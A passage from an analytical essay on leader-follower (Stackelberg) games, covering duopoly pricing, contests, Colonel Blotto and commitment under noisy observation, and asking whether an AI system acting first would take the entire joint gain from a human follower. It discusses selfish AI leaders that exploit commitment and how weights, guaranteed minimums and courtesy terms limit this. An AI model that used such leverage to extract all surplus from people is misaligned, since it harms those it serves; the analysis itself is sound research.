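Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical goods, again at no cost, and choose prices. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units. Its best price is 3 + *r*/4, which rises by a quarter of any increase in the rival's price, so prices are strategic complements. If both choose at once, each charges 4, sells 8 and earns 32.

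A leader knows that the follower will match a quarter of any price increase. At price *p* it earns *p*(15 − 1.75*p*), which is highest when *p* is 30/7, or about 4.29.

| | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, both choosing at once | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Leader | 4.29 | 7.5 | 32.14 |
| Follower | 4.07 | 8.14 | 33.15 |

Both firms gain, but the follower gains about 1.15 and the leader about 0.14. The leader's share is only 11%.

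When the leader raises its price by a small amount *e* from the equilibrium price of 4, the follower gains *e* extra sales at a price of 4, a benefit of 4*e*. The leader benefits only from the follower's increase of *e*/4, which is worth *e* to it. The leader also loses profit by charging more than it would like given the follower's price, and at the best commitment this loss is half of its benefit. The leader therefore gains about one eighth as much as the follower, which is half of the fraction of the price increase that the follower matches. If each firm's sales responded as strongly to the rival's price as to its own, at 12 − 2*p* + 2*r*, the follower would match half of any increase, but the leader would still get only 18% of the combined gain.

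Leadership also gives the firms only a small part of what they could gain together. If they could agree on a price of 6, each would earn 36, a joint gain of 8, whereas leadership brings about 1.3. These figures assume linear demand. Marini and Rodano, in *Lead, Follow or Cooperate?*, find that even in symmetric duopolies the ranking of payoffs from cooperation and sequential play varies greatly, particularly when demand is not linear.

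Buyers lose this time, because both prices rise. Consumer surplus falls from 64 to about 61.2, so buyers lose about twice as much as the firms gain. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, note that the older literature raised antitrust concerns about price leadership because it helps firms coordinate on higher prices. In these two examples, output leadership hurts the follower and helps buyers, while price leadership does the reverse.

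Economists worked out the contrast between prices and quantities in the 1980s. Van Damme and Hurkens cite three papers for the finding that a firm setting prices prefers moving first to moving simultaneously, and prefers moving last to both: Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985), Steve Dowrick's *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly* (1986), and Boyer and Moreaux's *Being a leader or a follower* (1987). Dowrick finds that each firm wants to lead if both firms' best replies slope downward, and wants the other to lead if both slope upward and the firms have similar profit functions.

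For identical firms that set prices, van Damme and Hurkens explain the second result by comparing profits. The leader charges more than the equilibrium price, and the follower undercuts it. The follower could have matched the leader's price, which would have earned each firm about 33.06, so it must earn at least that much by undercutting. It earns 33.15. The undercutting leaves the leader with less than 33.06, but still more than the 32 it could have earned by committing to the equilibrium price.

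### The gap in the follower's payoffs

Von Stengel's theorem on symmetric duopolies, mentioned earlier, is more general, because it doesn't require the best replies to slope up or down throughout. It has three main assumptions:

- The game is symmetric, so the two players have the same choices, and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs.
- There is only one symmetric equilibrium. In other words, exactly one choice is a best reply to itself.
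- Payoffs are monotonic along the best reply. If a player always replies optimally, then her payoff either always rises or always falls as the other player's choice increases.

Under these assumptions, the follower's payoff never falls between her own Nash payoff and the leader's payoff. In the output example she gets 9, less than her Nash payoff of 16, and in the price example she gets 33.15, more than the leader's 32.14. Von Stengel notes that earlier work on duopoly models in which firms choose when to move had missed this result.

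For a short proof, let *V*(*y*) be the most a player can get when the other player chooses *y*. Because the game is symmetric, *V* is the same for both players. The third assumption means that *V* is always rising or always falling, so suppose that it is rising. Suppose also that players choose from an interval and that each choice *y* has a single best reply *b*(*y*), which changes continuously with *y*.

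Let *N* be the Nash choice, *L* the leader's commitment and *F* = *b*(*L*) the follower's reply. The follower gets *V*(*L*), and each player's Nash payoff is *V*(*N*). The leader gets at most *V*(*F*), because that is the highest payoff possible against *F*.

1. If *L* is below *N*, then *V*(*L*) is below *V*(*N*), so the follower gets less than her Nash payoff.
2. If *L* is above *N*, we need to show that the follower's reply is lower than the leader's choice. At the top of the interval, the best reply cannot be any higher than the choice it answers. It also cannot equal that choice, since only *N* is a best reply to itself. As *b* is continuous and never crosses the line *b*(*y*) = *y* above *N*, it stays below that line everywhere above *N*. So *F* is below *L*, and *V*(*F*) is below *V*(*L*). The leader gets at most *V*(*F*), and the follower gets *V*(*L*), which is more.
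3. If *L* equals *N*, the commitment changes nothing and both players get their Nash payoffs. The theorem sets this borderline case aside.

If *V* is falling, the same argument works with "above" and "below" swapped. In the price example, *V*(*y*) = (12 + *y*)²/8. The follower gets *V*(4.29) = 33.15. The leader can get at most *V*(4.07) = 32.29, and gets 32.14.

The theorem does not determine which side of the gap the follower ends up on. That depends on which way the leader wants to move the follower's choice. A leader who benefits when the follower chooses more will raise its own choice if choices are strategic complements and lower it if they are substitutes. A leader who benefits when the follower chooses less will do the opposite. Drawing on a classification by Curtis Eaton, Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann give a standard example of each of the four combinations: outputs, prices, private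 contributions to a public good, and defence spending by hostile countries.

Suppose two neighbours each divide 12 hours between paid work and a shared garden, which is a public good. Each one's payoff is her own paid hours multiplied by the total hours spent on the garden, so each wants to garden less when the other gardens more. If they choose simultaneously, each gardens for 4 hours in equilibrium and gets 64. If one commits first, she does no gardening and gets 72, while the other gardens for 6 hours and gets 36.

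Suppose two countries are choosing how much to spend on defence. Each country's loss is its own spending plus four times the ratio of its rival's spending to its own, and each must spend at least 1. If they choose at the same time, each spends 4 and loses 8 in equilibrium. If one commits first, it spends only 2.52, and the follower cuts its spending to 3.17.

| | More from the other player is... | Choices are strategic... | Leader chooses... | Nash payoff | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
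|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | bad | substitutes | more | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Gardening | good | substitutes | less | 64 | 72 | 36 |
| Prices | good | complements | more | 32 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Defence | bad | complements | less | −8 | −7.56 | −6.35 |

In all four games, the follower loses when choices are strategic substitutes and does better than the leader when they are complements. This holds whether each player benefits or suffers when the other chooses more. With complements, the leader makes a concession to get one in return, and the follower's concession is smaller.

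The monotonicity assumption is necessary. Suppose two neighbours each choose how long to play music, from 0 to 4 hours. Each enjoys the other's music, but only up to a point, and prefers to play for half as long as the other. A neighbour who plays for *x* hours while the other plays for *y* gets a payoff of 4*y* − *y*² − (*x* − *y*/2)²/9. In the only equilibrium, neither plays and both payoffs are 0. A leader does best by committing to 3.2 hours. The follower then plays for 1.6, and the payoffs are 3.2 for the leader and 2.56 for the follower. The game and its only equilibrium are symmetric, yet the follower's payoff falls between the equilibrium payoff and the leader's. The ideal amount of music to hear is 2 hours, and the leader's 1.6 is closer to that than the follower's 3.2.

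### When the players differ

Without symmetry, the follower's payoff can also fall between her Nash payoff and the leader's payoff. This happens in the three-by-three game of the previous section when *d* is between 1 and 2.

A difference in costs is enough to cause this in the price example. Suppose firm A still has no costs but firm B pays *c* for each unit it makes.

| | Both choose at once | Firm leads | Firm follows |
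|---|---|---|---|
| A, when *c* = 1 | 34.17 | 34.32 | 35.22 |
| B, when *c* = 1 | 24.97 | 25.08 | 26.02 |
| A, when *c* = 8 | 51.34 | 51.57 | 51.44 |
| B, when *c* = 8 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.255 |

When *c* is 1 and A leads, B gets 26.02, which is more than its Nash payoff but less than A's 34.32 because B is the weaker firm. It is fairer to compare each firm's own payoffs in the two roles, and by that measure both firms still prefer to follow. When *c* is 8, A does better by leading than by following, even though prices are still strategic complements.

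The switch happens at a cost of about 7.2 in this example. In *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006), Amir and Stepanova prove more generally that a firm with a large enough cost lead has a first-mover advantage. Their earlier paper, *First and Second Mover Advantage in Asymmetric Price Duopoly* (2000), had already reported that one firm might prefer to lead even with linear demand and strategic complements.

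Van Damme and Hurkens find that both firms always prefer to follow in a linear model with unequal costs. This is consistent with the example here because they assume that each firm's unit cost is below a limit, which corresponds to 6 in this example, so their firms never differ enough for the preference to reverse.

When the players want different things from each other, the direction of the follower's reply can also mislead us about whether the follower gains. Suppose an imitator benefits from more invention, but more imitation harms the inventor. If the imitator copies more when there is more to copy, invention is a strategic complement for it. An inventor who leads will therefore commit to inventing less, to discourage copying, and this hurts the imitator. In the price and defence examples, the same kind of reply helped the follower.

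Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann derive a rule that covers both situations. They assume that each version of the game has one equilibrium and that each player's payoff always rises or always falls with the other's choice. If both players benefit when the other chooses more, or both are harmed, a player gains from following, compared with simultaneous play, when the choices are strategic complements for that player at the Nash equilibrium, and loses when they are substitutes. If one benefits and the other is harmed, the result is reversed. Only the slope of the follower's own best reply at the Nash equilibrium matters, so the rule also applies when that reply rises in some places and falls in others.

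### Contests

Contests, in which players spend effort to win a prize, are a good test of this rule because best replies in them usually rise and then fall. As her opponent's effort increases, a player first tries harder, but once it is high enough she begins to cut back.

Suppose a player who spends *x* against an opponent who spends *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), and each player loses what they spend. If the prize is worth 40 to both, each spends 10 in equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 10. A player gains nothing by committing first, because the leader's best choice is still to spend 10. The best reply to an opponent who spends *y* is √(40*y*) − *y*, which peaks at *y* = 10, so the follower hardly reacts when the leader spends slightly more or less than that. This is the borderline case of von Stengel's theorem.

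Now suppose the prize is worth 60 to one player. At the Nash equilibrium she spends 14.4, her opponent spends 9.6, and she wins 60% of the time. The economist Avinash Dixit called the player more likely to win the simultaneous game the favourite, and the other the underdog.

| | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 14.4 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 6.4 |
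| Favourite leads | 22.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Underdog leads | 13.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

Efforts are strategic complements for the favourite and strategic substitutes for the underdog. If the favourite leads, she commits to so much effort that the underdog reduces hers and loses more than half of her payoff. If the underdog leads, she commits to a small effort, the favourite reduces hers too, and both do better than in simultaneous play. The follower can therefore do better or worse than in simultaneous play, depending on which player leads. This can't happen in a symmetric game, because swapping the roles changes nothing.

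Both players here are better off when the underdog leads than when the favourite does. Total effort is also lowest when the underdog leads, at 20, compared with 24 when both choose at once and 30 when the favourite leads. Others may still prefer the favourite to lead if the effort has value outside the contest, as it may for an employer who runs a sales competition.

In the contests above, a player chooses only how much effort to make. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget of forces among several battlefields. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies the version in which each player gets a share of a battlefield's value equal to her share of the forces there. The players may value the battlefields differently, and the leader commits to a fixed division of her forces.

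Their worked example has two battlefields. The leader values the first at 1 and the second at 5, while the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower has a budget of 1. The table lists each player's forces on the first and second battlefields, in that order.

| Leader's budget | | Leader's forces | Follower's forces | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both choose at once | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
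| 2 | Leader commits | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | Both choose at once | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader commits | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |

With the larger budget, the leader moves forces to the battlefield she values most. The follower slightly reduces her small force there and gets more of the battlefield she prefers, so both gain. With the smaller budget, the leader instead sends more forces to the first battlefield as a decoy, although she values it less. The follower moves a third of her forces from the second battlefield to defend the first, so the leader gets a larger share of the second, worth 5, even though she has fewer forces there. The follower loses because the leader is now contesting the battlefield the follower values most.

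Between the two budgets there is one at which commitment changes neither player's payoff. Liu and colleagues observe that in this family of examples, both players gain from commitment when the leader's budget is above that level, and the follower loses when it is below. They don't prove that a larger budget has this effect in general, and they leave a systematic comparison of the follower's payoffs to later work.

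The paper proves that the leader's payoff is at most its Nash payoff multiplied by the ratio of the players' combined budget to the leader's own. A leader with twice the follower's budget can therefore gain at most 50% by leading, and in the example it gains about half of one percent. When the leader's budget is tiny, the bound allows very large relative gains, and the paper gives an extreme case in which the ratio of the leader's payoff to its Nash payoff grows without limit.

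These gains and losses arise only if the players disagree about the relative value of the battlefields. If each battlefield is worth, say, twice as much to the leader as to the follower, the leader's best commitment is its Nash strategy, because once the values are rescaled, one player's gain is always the other's loss.

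## Would an AI leader take the whole gain? The argument and the role of shared interests

In the examples so far where both players gained, the leader's share of the gain ranged from 11% to 100%. The argument that an AI leader would take everything starts from the quality game, in which a seller promises good service half the time and the customer gets 1, the same as she would get by staying away. Extending this result to an AI system as the seller and a person as the customer requires six premises.

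1. The game is one in which the leader's best commitment leaves the follower at her fallback, the payoff she would get if both sides chose at once.
2. The AI gives the human's payoff no weight.
3. The human sees the AI's commitment and believes it.
4. The AI knows her payoffs.
5. She chooses her best reply even when it is better by a negligible amount.
6. The AI holds the leader's role.

If all six conditions hold and the AI gains anything, it keeps the whole gain. The last four conditions are easy to miss because the quality game assumes them. A customer who doesn't believe the promise stays at home. A seller that doesn't know her payoffs can't tell that 50% is enough. If she won't bother to buy for a tiny gain, the seller has to offer her a larger one. If the customer leads instead, each side gets 1.

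### How often the follower ends at her fallback

Premise 1 is false as a claim about games in general. In the price example the follower took 89% of the joint gain, and in the Traveler's Dilemma the two players split it evenly. The premise also fails when the follower loses, as in the output example, where the follower's payoff fell from 16 to 9.

It does hold, or very nearly, in some games where the leader gains enormously. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, measures the value of commitment as the leader's payoff with commitment divided by its payoff without, and shows that this ratio has no upper limit even when each side has two actions. One of his games, with a small number set to 0.01, looks like this:

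| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Up gives the leader more than Down whatever the follower plays, so simultaneous play ends at Up and Left, where the leader gets 0.01. Committing to Down raises the leader's payoff to 0.99, and the follower gets 1 in both cases. If the leader can commit to a mix of the two actions, it plays each half the time and gets 0.995, but the follower's payoff drops to 0.5.

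The factor of 99 is less impressive than it looks, because adding 1 to all the leader's payoffs brings the ratio below 2 without changing anyone's choices.

Letchford's traffic example is closer to ordinary life. Two drivers are going to the same place, and most roads cost more when both use them. The final stretch of the main road costs 1 for a driver alone and 2 each if both use it. The leader can join that stretch directly for 0.02. The follower can join it through a connecting link, which costs her 2 to reach and 0.02 to use. She also has a private road that costs 4.03.

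If both drivers choose at once, both use the main road, and the leader's cost is 2.02 and the follower's 4.02. Suppose the leader instead commits to an otherwise pointless detour over the connecting link. Sharing the link would raise the follower's cost on the main road to 4.04, so she takes the private road at a cost of 4.03. The leader then has the final stretch to itself, and its cost falls to 1.04. The leader saves 0.98 and the follower loses 0.01 compared with choosing at once, but this outcome depends on her willingness to change roads to save 0.01. Letchford proves that in games like this with *n* drivers, where costs rise in proportion to traffic, commitment can reduce the leader's cost by a factor of up to *n*.

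*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) adds averages over randomly drawn games. But a ratio of the leader's payoffs can't settle premise 1, because it leaves out the follower's payoff.

### Splitting a game into common and conflicting parts

It seems natural that a follower should do better when the leader's interests are closer to hers. To check this, we need a way to measure how close they are. Write *A* for the leader's payoff in some outcome and *B* for the follower's, both in the same unit. Then

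*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2 and *B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2.

The term (*A* + *B*)/2 is the common part, which enters both payoffs in the same way. The term (*A* − *B*)/2 is the conflicting part, which one player gains and the other loses. Any game splits like this. For the quality game, the result is:

| | Payoffs (seller, customer) | Common part | Conflicting part |
|---|---|---|---|
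| Good service, buys | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Good service, does not buy | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bad service, buys | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad service, does not buy | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the common part were the whole game, so that both players received the number in that column. The customer would do better to buy whatever the quality of service, the seller would then provide good service, and each would get 2. In any game of pure common interest, the leader commits to its part of the outcome that is best for both, and the follower's best reply is to play her part. She gets the highest payoff in the game. Premise 2 makes no difference here, because a leader that ignores her payoff makes the same choice as one that cares about it.

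If the conflicting part were the whole game, the seller would receive the number in that column and the customer would lose it. Bad service would be better for the seller in both cases, so the customer would stay away, both would get 0, and leading wouldn't help the seller.

In a game of pure conflict, the follower's best reply is the one that is worst for the leader. The leader therefore looks for the mix of actions with the best worst case, and the most it can get is its security level. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the leader would get the same amount if the other player committed first and the leader replied as well as it could. Conitzer explains why this amount, the value of the game, is a reasonable prediction of what the players will average over time. A player getting less could switch to a mix that guarantees the value, and a player getting more would prompt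 the opponent to switch. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) remarks that the order of play has no effect on the value once players can mix, even though knowing the opponent's choice in advance is clearly valuable.

In a game of pure conflict, there is no gain for an AI leader to take. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that a leader also gets no more than its security level in weakly unilaterally competitive games, a somewhat wider class in which a player who helps herself by changing her own action never helps the other. They show that this result does not hold for several other classes that generalise pure conflict.

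The seller gains nothing from leading in either part of the quality game played alone, but it gains 1.5 when the parts are combined. The common part makes a purchase worth arranging, and the conflicting part prevents the two sides from arranging it without a commitment.

The size of the conflicting part does not reliably indicate how the gain divides. We can keep the common part of the quality game unchanged and multiply the conflicting part by a number *t*, so that *t* = 1 gives the original game.

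| *t* | Both choose at once | Seller commits | Promised chance of good service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2.21, 0.96 | 17% |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2.42, 1.42 | 83% |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0% |

At *t* = 0.5, bad service only mildly disappoints the customer, so the seller can bring her in with an occasional good visit, and she ends up slightly below her fallback. At *t* = 2, bad service hurts her so much that the seller must promise good service five times in six, and she gets 23% of the joint gain. At *t* = 3, she would get half of it. Above 3, no promise brings her in and the gain disappears. Between 1 and 3, a sharper conflict gives the customer a larger share because it makes her harder to attract.

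### A leader that cares a little

Work on making AI systems care about people would change premise 2 more directly than the other premises. Suppose the leader maximises its own payoff plus *w* times the follower's. With *w* = 0 the leader is selfish, and with *w* = 1 it maximises the total. Letchford contrasts the selfish leaders he studies with the benevolent leader in research on traffic routing, an authority that directs part of the traffic to reduce everyone's delay.

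The leader now maximises (1 + *w*) times the common part plus (1 − *w*) times the conflicting part. A leader with *w* = ½ therefore acts as if the conflicting part were a third of its real size, while the follower still chooses her reply using her full payoffs. The value of *w* doesn't affect the leader's choice under pure common interest. It doesn't under pure conflict either, as long as *w* is below 1, so even a leader that valued the follower's payoff at 99% of its own would choose as if it gave that payoff no weight.

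In the quality game, let *p* again be the probability of good service. As long as *p* is at least one half, the customer buys, and the seller maximises

(3 − *p*) + *w* × 2*p* = 3 + (2*w* − 1)*p*.

If *w* is below one half, this falls as *p* rises, so the seller promises the least that brings the customer in, and the seller gets 2.5 and the customer 1. If *w* is above one half, it rises with *p*, so the seller promises good service every time and each gets 2. At exactly one half, the seller is indifferent between these promises and anything in between. The payoffs jump because any increase in *p* gives the customer twice what the seller loses, whatever the starting level, so if one increase is worth making, all of them are.

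A seller with *w* = 0.49 thus treats the customer exactly as a wholly selfish seller does. In this game, premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs, because the AI can care about the human quite a lot and still take the whole gain.

The simultaneous game also changes once *w* passes one half, because good service becomes the seller's best reply to a purchase (2 + 2*w* is more than 3). Good service with a purchase is then an equilibrium. So are the old outcome, in which the seller provides bad service and the customer stays away, and one in which both mix. A binding commitment matters less here, because a seller that announces good service and is believed has no reason to go back on it. But the announcement doesn't prove that the seller will provide good service, because for any *w* below 2, a seller that planned bad service would also want the customer to buy and would make the same announcement.

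The output game behaves differently. The follower replies to the leader's output *q* with 6 − *q*/2, which is also the resulting price, so the leader earns *q*(6 − *q*/2) and the follower earns (6 − *q*/2)². Setting the derivative of the leader's weighted objective to zero gives

6 − *q* − *w*(6 − *q*/2) = 0, so *q* = 12(1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*).

The leader's output falls smoothly from 6 at *w* = 0 to 0 at *w* = 1. Even a slight concern for the follower lowers it, because the leader's profit is nearly flat around its best output, so producing a little less costs it almost nothing. At *w* = ½ the leader produces 4, and both firms earn their Nash payoff of 16.

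In the price game, a caring leader charges more, which raises the follower's profit further. The table lists the leader's gain, then the follower's, relative to simultaneous play between selfish players.

| Weight *w* | Quality game | Output game | Price game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5, 0 | +2, −7 | +0.14, +1.15 |
| 0.25 | +1.5, 0 | +1.63, −4.24 | −0.01, +2.37 |
| 0.5 | between (+1.5, 0) and (+1, +1) | 0, 0 | −0.49, +3.65 |
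| 0.75 | +1, +1 | −4.48, +7.04 | −1.34, +5.01 |
| 1 | +1, +1 | −16, +20 | −2.60, +6.45 |

A weight of one quarter leaves the customer no better off, recovers about 40% of the output follower's loss, and eliminates the price leader's entire gain. So even if we know that an AI system is "partly aligned" with the person replying to it, with some *w* between 0 and 1, we can't tell how they will divide the gain without also knowing the game. The value of *w* also depends on how we convert the person's payoffs into the leader's units, which is easy for money and hard for most other things.

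It also matters whose payoffs the leader gives weight to. In the output game, the leader's restraint raises the price from 3 at *w* = 0 to 4 at *w* = ½ and 6 at *w* = 1, and consumer surplus falls from 40.5 to 32 and then to 18. A leader that cares about its follower but not about consumers ends up restricting output as a cartel would, for the follower's benefit.

### A guaranteed minimum

One can also leave the leader's objective unchanged and require it to choose a commitment that gives the follower at least *m*. In the quality game, for *m* between 1 and 2, the seller promises good service with probability *m*/2 and gets 3 − *m*/2. If *m* is 1.5, it provides good service three times in four and gets 2.25. A minimum can therefore produce every division between (2.5, 1) and (2, 2), including those that a weight reaches only at exactly *w* = ½. It also doesn't require comparing the two players'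 payoffs, since *m* is in the follower's own units.

Someone still has to choose *m*. The most natural choice is to require that the follower end up no worse off than in simultaneous play, but this achieves little. Here it sets *m* = 1, which the seller already satisfies. With the levy on good service, the rule forces the seller to move from the half-and-half mix to guaranteed good service, which raises the customer's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the seller's from 2.5 to 2. But 1 is only the customer's Nash payoff, so the seller still has 100% of the gain. In the output game, the rule requires the follower to earn 16, which returns both firms to their Nash outputs and eliminates the leader's gain.

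The guarantee is much stronger if it applies to each purchase rather than to the average. A customer who buys and gets bad service receives 0, so guaranteeing at least 1 on every visit rules out bad service, and both sides get 2. The customer then gets twice the guaranteed minimum of *m* = 1, and the seller loses only 0.5.

### Promised payments

A leader could also promise money. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader commit to a strategy together with payments that depend on the outcome. One motive is that such payments often make cooperation possible, for example when one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma pays the other to cooperate. Their opening example shows that the follower may nevertheless lose. The leader picks the column here, and its payoff still comes first:

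| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the leader, so in simultaneous play the follower chooses Middle. The leader then gets 0 and the follower gets 2. To get her to choose Left, the leader commits to playing Top one third of the time and promises to pay her 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of her actions are now worth 2/3 to her, she chooses Left, and the leader gets 1/3. The leader has gained 1/3 and the follower has lost 4/3, even though she receives the payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the leader needs both tools to get a positive payoff in this game, because Left never beats Right without payments and never beats Middle without the random mix.

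A self-interested leader pays the follower only to change her choice, so it pays just enough to make the new choice as good for her as her best unpaid alternative. So whatever strategy the leader adopts, the follower ends up with what she would have got by replying optimally to that strategy without payments. Payments can help her only if they cause the leader to adopt a strategy that is better for her.

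They may do the reverse. Take a seller in the quality game that can commit only to a fixed action. Without payments, it must provide good service to make a sale, and the customer gets 2. If it can pay her, it can instead provide bad service and give her 1 for buying. It then earns 3 − 1 = 2, the same as from good service, and she gets only 1. If good service cost the seller even slightly more, it would prefer the payment, and her gain would vanish. A seller that can commit to randomizing between good and bad service never pays, because attracting her with better service costs it half as much as cash would.

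### Courtesy

Research on self-driving cars offers a protection that combines a weight with a minimum. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that planning methods based on leadership games can make a car aggressive. The car predicts how a human driver will respond to each manoeuvre and chooses the one with the best predicted result for itself. Cars that plan this way cut people off or inch forward at intersections to go first. Premises 4 and 5 hold in the paper's model, since the car knows the human driver's costs and the driver responds as well as she can.

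Sun and colleagues' remedy is to add a weighted courtesy term to the car's cost. The term equals the human's cost minus what her cost would have been in some baseline situation, or zero if she is no worse off than in the baseline. They considered using her whole cost instead, but that would penalise the car for inconvenience it didn't cause and might make it too cautious. They give the car no credit for making her better off than the baseline, citing the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

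In their simulations, a selfish car that wanted to change lanes squeezed in ahead of the human and made her brake. As the weight on courtesy rose, the car left a larger gap, and with the largest weight the human could keep her speed. When she was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her. Adding the courtesy term also brought predicted trajectories significantly closer to what human drivers did in recordings of real traffic. This suggests people who could push in often give some weight to other drivers.

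The baseline matters as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues try three, which describe what the human's cost would have been if

- the car had not been there,
- the car had done everything it could to help her, or
- the car had kept doing what it was already doing.

When the car changes lanes in front of the human driver, all three baselines lead to the same result, because under each she would have driven on undisturbed. The results differ when she is waiting to turn right and the car is coming from her left. If the baseline is that the car keeps going, she would have had to slow down anyway, so a courteous car goes first. Under the other two, she would have turned at once, so the car slows down to let her.

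The outcome of the quality game depends on the baseline in the same way. If the seller weren't there, or always provided bad service, the customer would stay at home and get 1. The half-and-half mix already gives her an average of 1, so with either baseline the courtesy term is zero, whatever its weight. If the baseline is a seller doing all it can for her, she would get 2, and a weight above one half makes the seller provide good service every time.

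In the output game with the Nash outputs as the baseline, a courtesy weight of one half or more keeps the leader's output at 4. By contrast, raising an ordinary weight on the follower's profit keeps lowering the leader's output and pushes the leader's profit below the Nash level. Courtesy therefore makes up the follower's losses without giving away the leader's own gain, but it never gives the follower more than the baseline.

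### Letting the follower commit too

All of these protections depend on the leader. The follower might do better if she could make her own commitments, conditional on the leader's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves that in any two-person game, simple conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what she could secure alone. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without them.

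In the quality game, this means the customer could get 1, 1.5 or 2 while the seller gets 2.5, 2.25 or 2, respectively. Both could also get 1, with no gain at all. The theorem shows that these divisions are possible, but not which one the players would reach. Its setting does remove what hurts the customer most in leadership games, where she can only reply to an offer and cannot commit to refusing a bad one.

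## Whether the human can see and trust the commitment

The argument that an AI leader would take the whole gain also assumes that the person who replies sees the AI's commitment and believes it. A commitment the person can't see doesn't change their reply. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the person sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

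### A report that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the seller in the quality game fixes its service first and cannot change it. The customer then gets a report on the service that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell's argument concerns equilibria in which neither side randomizes.

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the seller always chose good service. The customer would know this before she read the report.
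2. A report of bad service would then have to be a mistake, so she would buy whatever the report said.
3. Since she would buy anyway, the seller would get 3 from bad service and only 2 from good. It would switch, so this is not an equilibrium.
4. If the seller always chooses bad service, she ignores the report and stays away, and the seller has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium, and each side gets 1.

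If the report is perfect, the second step fails, because a report of bad service would prove that the seller had chosen it. The argument works in any game where the follower always has a single best reply. In those games, the equilibria in fixed strategies are the same as in the simultaneous game, however small the noise.

Noise takes away the customer's entire gain, but other followers should welcome it. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. Each player gets 4 if both choose at once, but if the leader's commitment is visible, the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2. Noise returns the follower's payoff to 4.

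Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the leadership outcome when the noise is small. The quality game has one too. With a 1% error rate, its three equilibria are:

| Chance of good service | She buys after a good report | She buys after a bad report | Seller's payoff | Customer's payoff |
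|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 51% of the time | never | 1.01 | 1 |
| 99% | always | 49% of the time | 1.99 | 1.98 |

In the last row, the seller provides bad service just often enough that a bad report is equally likely to be true or false. The customer is therefore indifferent after seeing one and buys about half the time. The lost sales make good and bad service equally profitable for the seller. This equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time, the same threshold that Turocy finds for Bagwell's example.

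Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium, and the combined theory selects the one near the leadership outcome. To see which equilibrium people reach, Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 142 participants play a similar game for money. The follower earned 4.80 marks if the leader's advantage disappeared and 2.40 if it survived, which it did. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders chose the leadership action in the final round. With 10% noise, only about a third of leaders chose it at first, but in a longer session 9 of 11 did so in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly treated the report as if it were the action itself. Across the noisy sessions, only 7.5% of those who saw the leadership signal responded as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. Trusting the report cost followers half of what they could have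 earned, although no single follower could have done better by ignoring a report that was nearly always right.

Noise in observing the commitment can do more damage when there are more players, but *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that for almost all payoffs at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives approximately.

Observing the leader can also take effort, such as the time to read a contract. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader even slightly lowers the follower's payoff, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. In the earlier examples, this would raise the output follower's profit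 from 9 to 16 and lower the price follower's from 33.15 to 32. The result does not apply to every game. If checking lowers the customer's payoff by 0.05, the quality game still has an equilibrium in which service is good 95% of the time and she checks half the time, giving the seller 2 and her 1.9. Commitment also regains its value when players make occasional mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that the same happens in contests when the follower can choose how much payoff to give up for a more precise signal.

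### Checking a promise about odds

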